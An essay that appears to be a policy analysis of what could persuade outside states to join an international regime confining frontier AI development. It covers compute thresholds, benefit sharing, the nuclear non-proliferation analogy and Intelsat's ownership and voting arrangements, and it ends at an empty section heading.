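# What Could Persuade Outside States to Join a Frontier AI Consolidation Regime

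## What outside states are asked to give up and what they can be offered

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few competing companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. A consolidation regime would confine this work to one project, or to a few supervised ones, and bar it everywhere else. No such regime exists, but researchers have drafted several since 2023. None would achieve much if capable states stayed outside, so the drafters have to explain what those states would get for joining.

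The case for having fewer developers rests on the possibility of a failure that nobody can correct afterwards. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a sufficiently capable AI system might prevent people from trying again. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) proposed calling an attempt "critical" when making it is likely to rule out further attempts. Suppose each of n developers makes one critical attempt, with an independent chance p of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 percent, this chance is 5 percent with one developer and about 23 percent with five. Independence is doubtful, since developers copy each other's methods and might well succeed or fail together. Readers of the same essay disagree about how much developers can learn from earlier failures that do no lasting harm.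 The more they can learn, the lower p will be on the critical attempt, and the less there is to gain from reducing n.

Competition can also raise the danger by making companies race harder. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that each gain by arriving early but would all suffer from a catastrophe at any one of them. In an illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The 75 percent is an input taken from someone else's worked example, and the other figures are outputs of the model. Gan holds the total danger at any given speed constant, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. With three companies, a common limit on research lowers the probability to 6 percent without a merger, which is an awkward result for advocates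 of a single project. Supervising a few developers might therefore achieve most of the safety gain, if the supervisors can control speed. The safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no such limit.

### What joining demands

A member gives up training its own frontier models. Drafters usually set the limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggested that only their proposed consortium could train models above 10^24 FLOP. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^27, which members could cross only with the joint project's approval and oversight. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can,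 a stricter definition than many authors use.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, return to a limit of 10^24 FLOP and would apply it to everyone, so their agreement begins as a halt. A globally monitored joint project comes later, as one of the conditions for ending the halt, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The limit is low enough that a member could not train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which by Scher and colleagues' figures took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

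Inspection would apply to smaller-scale computing than the training ban. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities could afford. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Members would also have to outlaw some machine-learning research, and interviews and whistleblowers would help detect violations.

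A state that agrees not to train frontier models also has to depend on models that others build, on terms it may have little power to change. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a country that plans around promised benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. Most states have no frontier developer today and already depend on foreign models, but by joining they would give up the right to change that later.

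Scher and colleagues think the rules must eventually cover every country. They estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

A government could partly consolidate frontier AI development without a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a national project that takes up so much compute (the chips and data centres for training and running models) that nobody else within its reach can train frontier models. This might be enough to consolidate development domestically, but it would not stop a foreign government that has its own chips.

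### Three kinds of outside state

An outside state is one that has not joined the regime. The terms it can ask for depend heavily on what it could do if it refused to join.

A rival state is one that competes with the regime's leader and could reach the frontier itself. If the United States led, the main rival would be China; if others led, it could be the United States. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named those two as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. A rival's refusal to join directly defeats the regime's purpose, and a merger among friendly developers might even provoke that refusal. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says a merger would reduce racing between Western projects, but leaves open whether China would speed up in response.

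Supplier states control inputs that frontier developers cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML, the dominant maker of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea hold other essential parts of the supply chain. The United States has had to coordinate with all four over its restrictions on chip exports to China. A supplier that refused to join could withhold its products or sell them to the regime's rivals. Forethought would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members for this reason. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its role in the chip supply chain, to improve the chances that China joins.

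Most states have no realistic way to build frontier AI and little control over the supply chain. They can still buy chips, host data centres for others, or fail to enforce the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cited a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, probably about 30, could gather enough compute for a leading model, and warned that the number would grow. None of these states has much bargaining power alone, but a banned project might move to any of them.

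The term "middle power" applies to states in more than one of these groups. It means any state with real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer, which includes Japan, a supplier, and Brazil, which is not one.

### Inducements and penalties

The drafts combine inducements, which are benefits a state receives on condition that it joins or complies, with penalties for staying out. Hausenloy and colleagues offer membership and shared benefits, and would put export controls on states that do not sign. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements, with economic sanctions if those prove too weak. Under Forethought's plan, even non-members receive benefits if they stop frontier training, while states that continue lose all AI-related trade.

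Whether a term is an inducement or a penalty depends on what the state had before. In January 2025, people in all but seven UN member states could use ChatGPT, except in some parts of Ukraine. A regime that later made such access conditional on membership would be threatening a penalty, even if it called the access an inducement. Access to a stronger model that the state could not otherwise get would be an inducement. A state will join only if membership is worth more than its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it does not join. Inducements raise the value of joining, while penalties lower the value of the outside option and also give the state a reason to resent the regime.

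### What a regime can offer

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen international access to what AI produces. They divide it by stage of production into sharing the resources that go into AI, the resulting systems, and the money earned from them. These categories don't include votes or security assurances, but Forethought's plan relies on both.

Resources include chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local developers of AI services, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. Sharing resources can put the giver at a considerable disadvantage, because chips and engineers are scarce and the recipient may become a competitor or misuse what it gets. States that want their own AI industry would value these resources most, which conflicts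 with the regime's aim of keeping developers few. Renting out compute over the internet eases this conflict somewhat, because the provider can check what customers are running and cut them off, but that power also gives recipients a reason to hesitate. Chips are also of limited use without people who know how to use them, and by one count only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

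Access to finished systems requires less of the recipient. The Export-Import Bank of the United States finances foreign purchases of American AI, though it authorised only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. The giver pays for the subsidy and the compute to serve extra users, and it accepts some risk of misuse. If it shares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot take them back. Cheaper access would clearly help poorer states without leverage, because in early 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A rich supplier can already pay the market price, so it would instead want assured access, a promise that it can keep using frontier models that others build and control.

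Money is the most flexible offer. Forethought would reserve 10 percent of the joint project's equity for states in good standing, half of it in equal national shares and half by population. With some 190 countries, each equal share would be less than 0.03 percent of the project, and that stake might be worth a great deal or very little. Voters in the giving country may resent the visible cost, and the record on foreign aid is poor. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Low-income states would gain most, since they could spend the money on whatever they lack. A share of profits does much less for a rival worried about its security, because it brings neither control nor capability.

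Votes give outside states some control. In Forethought's plan, the United States holds 52 percent and the eight other founders share 15 percent. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but releasing a model's weights, for instance, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Sharing control this way would slow the leader and limit its freedom of action. Suppliers have the most reason to insist on votes because they have something to trade for them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect influence to attract weaker states too, since they would otherwise be left out of a technology race. A rival would probably want more than a minority vote.

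Security assurances address a different worry, that the regime will use its AI against outside states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could gain a large enough lead to dominate every other state. Outsiders who expected this might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. Forethought's draft treaty therefore promises states in good standing that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This promise is easy to announce but much harder to make credible, because it would have to hold when the regime was strongest and breaking it was tempting. The plan includes physical checks, such as kill switches in the data centres, but it gives them to the founding members, so a rival outside that group, which has the most to fear, would have to rely on the text of the treaty.

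### Why the giver's motive matters

Dennis and colleagues also distinguish between reasons for sharing, which affect the conditions attached to an offer. Some governments and institutions want to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries. Their conditions, if any, concern need and how the aid is used. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, go further and argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. A government that accepted this would find it hard to deny those benefits to people whose rulers had refused to join, but if countries receive the benefits whether or not they join, the benefits give them no reason to do so.

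Others share to promote technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. This aim conflicts with consolidation at the frontier, but the two can coexist below the training threshold, where a member could still build smaller models for its own languages or its farmers.

The remaining motives are geopolitical, and Dennis and colleagues distinguish four:

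- To spread safety standards, a frontier state can make access conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the nuclear bargain tied civilian technology to restraint.
- To calm a race, it can promise benefits to states that might otherwise compete, so that losing costs them less. The choice of benefit matters here. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe which suggests that sharing the technology itself can narrow the gap and draw a lagging state into a race it would have sat out.
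- To improve collective security, it can share defensive tools, for example against cyberattacks. The giver gains from wide use, so it has little reason to attach conditions. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit.
- To strengthen partnerships, it can ask for diplomatic support or for help in keeping chips from a competitor. An offer on those terms may win over a supplier, but the competitor is often the rival state that a consolidation regime most needs as a member.

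One programme can serve several of these motives until they conflict. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Any such combination faces a hard choice if a poor country takes the benefits and then breaks the rules on restraint. Cutting the country off would harm the people the programme was meant to help, but continuing the benefits would show every other member that the rules are optional.

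## Trading civilian benefits for restraint, as in the nuclear bargain

Several researchers and AI executives want to offer outside states civilian technology in return for restraint, a version of the deal that helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear deal took shape between 1953 and 1970, and its terms changed considerably in that time. The AI proposals copy some of those terms closely and leave out others.

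### What the nuclear powers offered and asked

President Eisenhower made the first offer on 8 December 1953, in his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly. He proposed that the governments with nuclear programmes, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would guard this stock and distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity, particularly in regions short of power. Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would gradually reduce the material available for weapons, but he did not ask other countries to renounce nuclear weapons.

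The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, though it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, stresses its "dual mandate". The agency promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and tries to ensure that its own assistance serves no military purpose. At first this restraint applied only to the assistance, so a country could accept a research reactor under inspection and still run a weapons programme, as long as it kept the two separate.

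The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, asked for much more. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and non-weapon states. Safeguards, in the table below, are the inspections and technical measures used to check that a country uses nuclear material only as agreed.

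| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help a non-weapon state acquire them |
| II | Non-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-weapon states | To accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| III | All members, as exporters | To supply non-weapon states with nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards |
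| IV | All members | To respect each other's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

In the nuclear bargain, non-weapon states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and opened their nuclear sites to inspectors. In return they got recognition of a right to civilian nuclear power, a promise of help that set no amounts or dates, and a promise of talks on disarmament. Their side is much easier to check, because inspectors can catch a country diverting plutonium, while it is hard to prove that a government has negotiated in bad faith.

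The treaty itself was fairly mild towards countries that stayed out. Under Article III, members could still sell them reactors and fuel if those goods were under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of the main exporting countries, didn't make sales conditional on safeguards over everything nuclear the buyer had until 1992.

### Safety rules in return for chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an AI framework with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI domestically to a common safety standard. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would work to keep non-members from acquiring high-risk systems, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe intends these commitments to support one another, with the benefits compensating members for accepting regulation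 and the controls stopping outsiders from undercutting it.

Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help write the terms from the beginning, since some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's benefit programmes fell short, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. An intergovernmental body would issue standards, which each member would put into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and powerful members such as the United States would also use intelligence and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and models, a much harsher exclusion than the one in the original NPT.

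O'Keefe would require less of members than the NPT does. A member would accept something like Article III, with outside checks on its developers, but nothing like Article II. It could continue or start building frontier models, as long as it regulated them. This makes joining easier for a country such as France, which has a developer of its own. However, *Chips for Peace* would therefore reduce the number of frontier developers only among non-members. A consolidation regime would have to add a further demand, and the benefits on offer would have to be enough to persuade states to accept that too.

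Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a related scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), drawing on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of their own AI developers meets international standards. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the scheme would apply to models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold specialised chips from those jurisdictions. The main benefit of complying is trade, which most states already have, so the scheme works mostly by penalising states that don't comply.

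Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect companies and data centres directly, much as the IAEA does nuclear facilities. It would also develop safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield takes this idea from the export rule in Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are based there.

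A state left out of the Secure Chips Agreement could not build up enough new chips to compete at the frontier, though it could regain access by complying. Belfield expects that big importers with weak regulation, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, might resent this. China is a harder case. The agreement would give it a way out of export controls, which the present controls do not, but Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. If China could not join the agency that certifies compliance, it could not use this way out in practice.

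### Coalitions that keep the frontier for themselves

Belfield also describes a joint project, the US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. The US government, its allies and Western companies would pool money to build data centres and train frontier models. Allies would also contribute chips, engineers and energy, and would get access to the trained models, either over the internet or through licensed organisations in their own countries. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' financial contributions affected how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft.

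Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, after informing or consulting its allies. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security services. The allies' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. Belfield considers whether they could build a rival project, with chip technology from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Their threat to leave is only partly credible, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

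Of Belfield's proposals, this partnership comes closest to consolidation. If it went well, chipmakers could sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually only to it. Private developers could then join the partnership or work on smaller models. Belfield prefers this to an outright ban, although the effect on a company that could no longer buy the chips might be similar. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage. It would lose the chance to compete at the frontier, but might receive some information about training runs as reassurance.

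Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described an inner and an outer coalition in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The inner coalition of democracies would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other close allies for their industry. He likened it to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

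The outer coalition, open to non-democracies, would be modeled on Atoms for Peace and the NPT. Its members would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the inner coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would agree not to pursue superintelligence, to make safety commitments and to accept limits on uses with military potential. These terms are the clearest equivalent of the NPT's Article II in any of these proposals. The outer states would have no obvious say in the inner coalition's decisions, and a state that refused to join would lose both the benefits and the promise of non-aggression. Aschenbrenner would offer terms to China and other adversaries once it was clear that the United States would win.

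The Quebec Agreement is not a very encouraging precedent for allies. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, move quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to more and more countries in return for help promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same terms than to fight a stronger opponent.

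Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gave a fuller account of membership. Countries in the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits and defend one another. They would have to deny the supply chain to adversaries and maintain safeguards against the use of AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards. Outsiders would lose access to the supply chain, the benefits and the protection, and Amodei wants staying out to become less and less attractive.

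These terms might well appeal to a middle power, but they do little for consolidation. A member with free access to chips could train its own frontier models, and nothing in Amodei's list forbids it. The nuclear comparison also applies differently to members and outsiders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But Article I of the NPT bars the transfer of nuclear weapons to allies as well as enemies. Free exchange among members is closer to Article IV's treatment of reactor fuel, which comes with safeguards.

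Amodei took a version of the plan to the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026. According to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, he asked heads of government at a closed lunch for structured access to frontier models, a trade framework for chips that excludes China, and joint responses to AI risks in areas such as cybersecurity and bioterrorism. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a US-led coalition. Nobody made a binding commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

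Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the emerging exchange more plainly than the heads of government did. He told reporters that the United States would lead work on common standards, which would be a pathway to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Allies already had such access, so this was partly an offer not to take it away. Losing access was easy to imagine that week because Washington had just put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. French President Emmanuel Macron remarked that one government could "turn off the switch", according to *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit* (Nusca, 2026).

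None of this was meant to attract China, at least for now. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a goal of leading China by 12 to 24 months and argues that safety talks go best when the American lead is large. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked a September article in which Amodei called for further restrictions on China. Sputnik and Global Times are both state-run, and a hostile editorial is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private, but it does suggest that China sees the coalition's opening moves as containment.

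The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests too, mainly because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so even the winner of a race would lose. An advocate of the entente can answer that a long lead would leave time to solve the control problem, but this assumes the coalition would use its lead to work on safety. Neither the 2024 essay nor the 2026 one includes a requirement that members slow down.

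### Counting chips and counting uranium

The analogy is strongest for physical inputs. Compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", as Scholefield and colleagues put it, quoting earlier research. A large data centre is hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to sell chips, and an inspector can count them. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry. The chips to be tracked make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate that Belfield helped to make.

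Chips have an advantage over uranium as an inducement because they go out of date. Stockpiled highly enriched uranium lasts for centuries, but a country with a stockpile of AI chips falls behind within a few years unless it can buy the next generation, so suppliers keep their leverage after the first delivery.

The number of chips, however, is a weaker indicator of danger than the weight of uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly what a country needs for a first bomb, and physics keeps those figures fairly stable. No such figure exists for AI. Scholefield and colleagues review proposed thresholds for international oversight that range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute needed for a given capability, and two researchers cited in the review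 would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would make all four of the paper's proposals much less compelling.

Control of chips also weakens if an outsider learns to make them. O'Keefe thinks an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken *Chips for Peace* unless China were a member. Anthropic's paper of May 2026 suggests that China was not close to building one, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the same paper says that Chinese developers had stayed only months behind American ones, partly by evading export controls and by training their models on the outputs of American models. Enriched uranium can't be copied in that second way, because access to the electricity it generates doesn't help a state make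 more of it.

### Separating the benefit from the danger

Nuclear suppliers could offer something useful that was not itself a weapon. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent. Civilian and military uses were never completely separate, because the same centrifuges can produce both grades and reactors create plutonium as they run. Still, a country can generate electricity with imported fuel without learning how to enrich uranium. Suppliers could therefore promise civilian nuclear cooperation under Article IV without directly contradicting the weapons ban in Article II.

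A general-purpose model's useful and dangerous capabilities are often the same. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and chain them together for an attack. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. A government that received such a model to protect its hospitals would also gain the means to break into someone else's. The coalition could offer narrower or older models, but these are less valuable to the recipient, particularly if attackers have newer ones.

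Belfield's answer is to copy how suppliers handle reactor fuel. A central plant can enrich uranium to a low level and ship it to power stations under inspection. Similarly, the allied project could train a model and send it to licensed organisations. The International AI Agency could oversee these organisations to prevent them from copying the model or giving it dangerous capabilities through further training. Unlike a stolen fuel rod, a stolen model can be copied and given to anyone with enough compute to run it. The coalition could reduce this risk by running the model in its own data centres and selling access over the internet. However, recipients would then lose the model as soon as the coalition cut off access, whereas a reactor keeps running for a while after fuel deliveries stop.

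O'Keefe also notes that AI models and chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. The benefits could therefore be far more valuable than nuclear power ever was, which ought to make the offer more attractive. But cutting off an excluded state would also do far more harm to ordinary people and businesses, so the coalition might hesitate to carry out the threat.

### Agreement, inspections and time

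Belfield answers three arguments from critics who reject the IAEA model altogether. The first is that software cannot be inspected like uranium. Belfield replies that frontier training needs buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity. The second is that the IAEA has failed, but most assessments contradict this, and 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. The third, that governments do not agree about the danger, is harder to dismiss. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do. Belfield saw considerable agreement among the leading states in 2024 that frontier AI might threaten national security, and expected government tests of models to produce better evidence. Axios reported that by June 2026 even the Trump administration, which had long favoured light regulation, had moved to voluntary safety testing and export controls on models. Still,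 governments that agree the technology is dangerous have yet to agree that only a few should build it.

Time is a bigger obstacle. More than 16 years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the NPT's entry into force. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for comprehensive inspections dates from the early 1970s. Belfield says the AI institutions may take years or decades to develop and treats gradual growth as a strength. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if current trends continued for only another year or two, AI would probably reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If this is roughly right, a regime cannot wait for inspection methods to mature as the nuclear one did. It would have to start with the parts that already exist, mainly export controls, so outside states would face the penalty well before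 they received the benefits.

### The missing Article VI

In one respect the AI proposals would require more of the leading states than the NPT, which does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own facilities. O'Keefe's safety standards would apply to every member, and the United States would have to regulate its own developers first. This could matter to outside states, which are exposed to an American AI accident whether they join or not. O'Keefe admits that this approach may not work if governments start building frontier AI themselves, because they are less likely to regulate their own projects strictly.

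No proposal has a clear counterpart to Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear-weapon states agreed to negotiate on giving up the advantage the treaty recognised. Aschenbrenner's promise not to attack the outer coalition limits how the leaders may use their power but does not reduce it. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join the coalition, which would end the exclusion of outsiders without requiring the leaders to give anything up. Belfield mentions a future arms-control agreement for AI, modelled on the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, but leaves it for others to develop.

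Article VI gave the other members an agreed basis for complaint, which they have used at one treaty conference after another. How much this matters is open to doubt, because the article set no deadline and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. Belfield expects critics to object that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The nuclear-weapon states could at least reply that they had promised to work towards ending the division. An AI coalition could make a comparable promise, for example to negotiate limits on its own military use of AI or to widen control over the most advanced systems by a fixed date. Either promise would require the leaders to give up some of the advantage that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the coalition to secure.

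## Offering a vote and a share in one joint AGI project

A state that accepts civilian benefits in return for restraint still depends on somebody else's programme. Some researchers propose making it a part-owner instead. They argue that a government with a share of the profits and a say in the decisions has less reason to build AGI itself. Their proposals differ considerably in how large a share and how much say they offer.

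### MAGIC

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the strictest version, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the world's only permitted developer of advanced AI. Signatories would at first enforce the ban on other developers through cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run. The consortium would work in one heavily guarded facility, or perhaps a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

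MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and would move on to stronger ones only after proving the early ones safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Signatories would therefore receive scientific results first, such as medical discoveries made with narrow AI systems. Sharing these results with one more country would cost almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later, if at all, and the proposal has no formula for dividing them. A signatory would give up its own programme at once and might wait a long time for the main reward.

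The members' influence is equally unclear. Hausenloy and colleagues want an early, credible commitment that every country can join, but they also want few people to see the research, because leaked methods could be dangerous. As a compromise, they propose wide participation in the moratorium but limited participation in the most advanced work. They expect states to join even without access to the research, for economic benefits and greater safety. But they propose no voting rules. They also explicitly do not address whether governments would accept such a regime, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans.

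### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, had a much more detailed bargain. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

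*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), published in the UK Treaty Series, required each member to pay a fixed percentage, its quota, of an estimated cost of $200 million, and gave it the same percentage of ownership in the satellites. The quotas followed estimates of international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The American quota was 61 percent, against 8.4 percent for Britain and 6.1 percent each for France and West Germany. Vatican City had 0.05 percent, or $100,000. All users of the satellites paid a charge, and part of that money went to the members as a return on their investment.

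Votes matched quotas, which gave the United States 61 percent. The governing committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. When it couldn't, a simple majority could settle ordinary business, so the United States could decide alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, and those three countries could then supply all of it. The United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. New members could take at most 17 percent in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion, so the American vote could fall no lower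 than 50.6 percent (0.83 × 61).

European governments accepted these terms mainly because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not good enough. The Americans could have gone ahead alone, since Comsat had ordered its first satellite before the agreements existed and its $200 million share sale was oversubscribed. Membership also gave the Europeans more than telephone circuits. They could use inventions from the jointly funded work in the satellite system without paying royalties, though this did not cover rockets. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, contracts were to go to members' industries roughly in proportion to quotas. A member could also leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

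The terms were also temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and all sides expected the American technological lead to have narrowed by then. Europe accepted a weak position for a few years in return for a chance to renegotiate from a stronger one. Washington compromised because it needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies, and because it wanted a Cold War propaganda victory in developing countries, which a system imposed by one country would have spoiled.

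The renegotiation went largely as the Europeans had hoped. The permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. Each member's investment share was now based on its use of the satellites. Every state had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. On the Board of Governors, which ran the system, no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their weight. A governor with 40 percent could therefore block a decision unless nearly all the other governors supported it. Comsat's role as manager ended in 1979.

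A commenter in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that membership in a joint project removes a country's incentive to develop frontier AI itself. Intelsat's history supports this only modestly. Members did rely on the common system in the 1960s, but they had little choice, since the United States had the only Western rockets and a 1965 presidential memorandum barred it from launching communications satellites for anyone else. Canada had a domestic satellite by 1972, and France and Germany launched one together in 1974. Europe had its own rocket by 1979 and a regional satellite system a few years later. Intelsat's permanent agreement allowed its assembly only to make recommendations about such systems. These countries remained part-owners of Intelsat while they built alternatives, and the Soviet Union, which had stayed outside, set up a rival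 network.

### The shares in Intelsat for AGI

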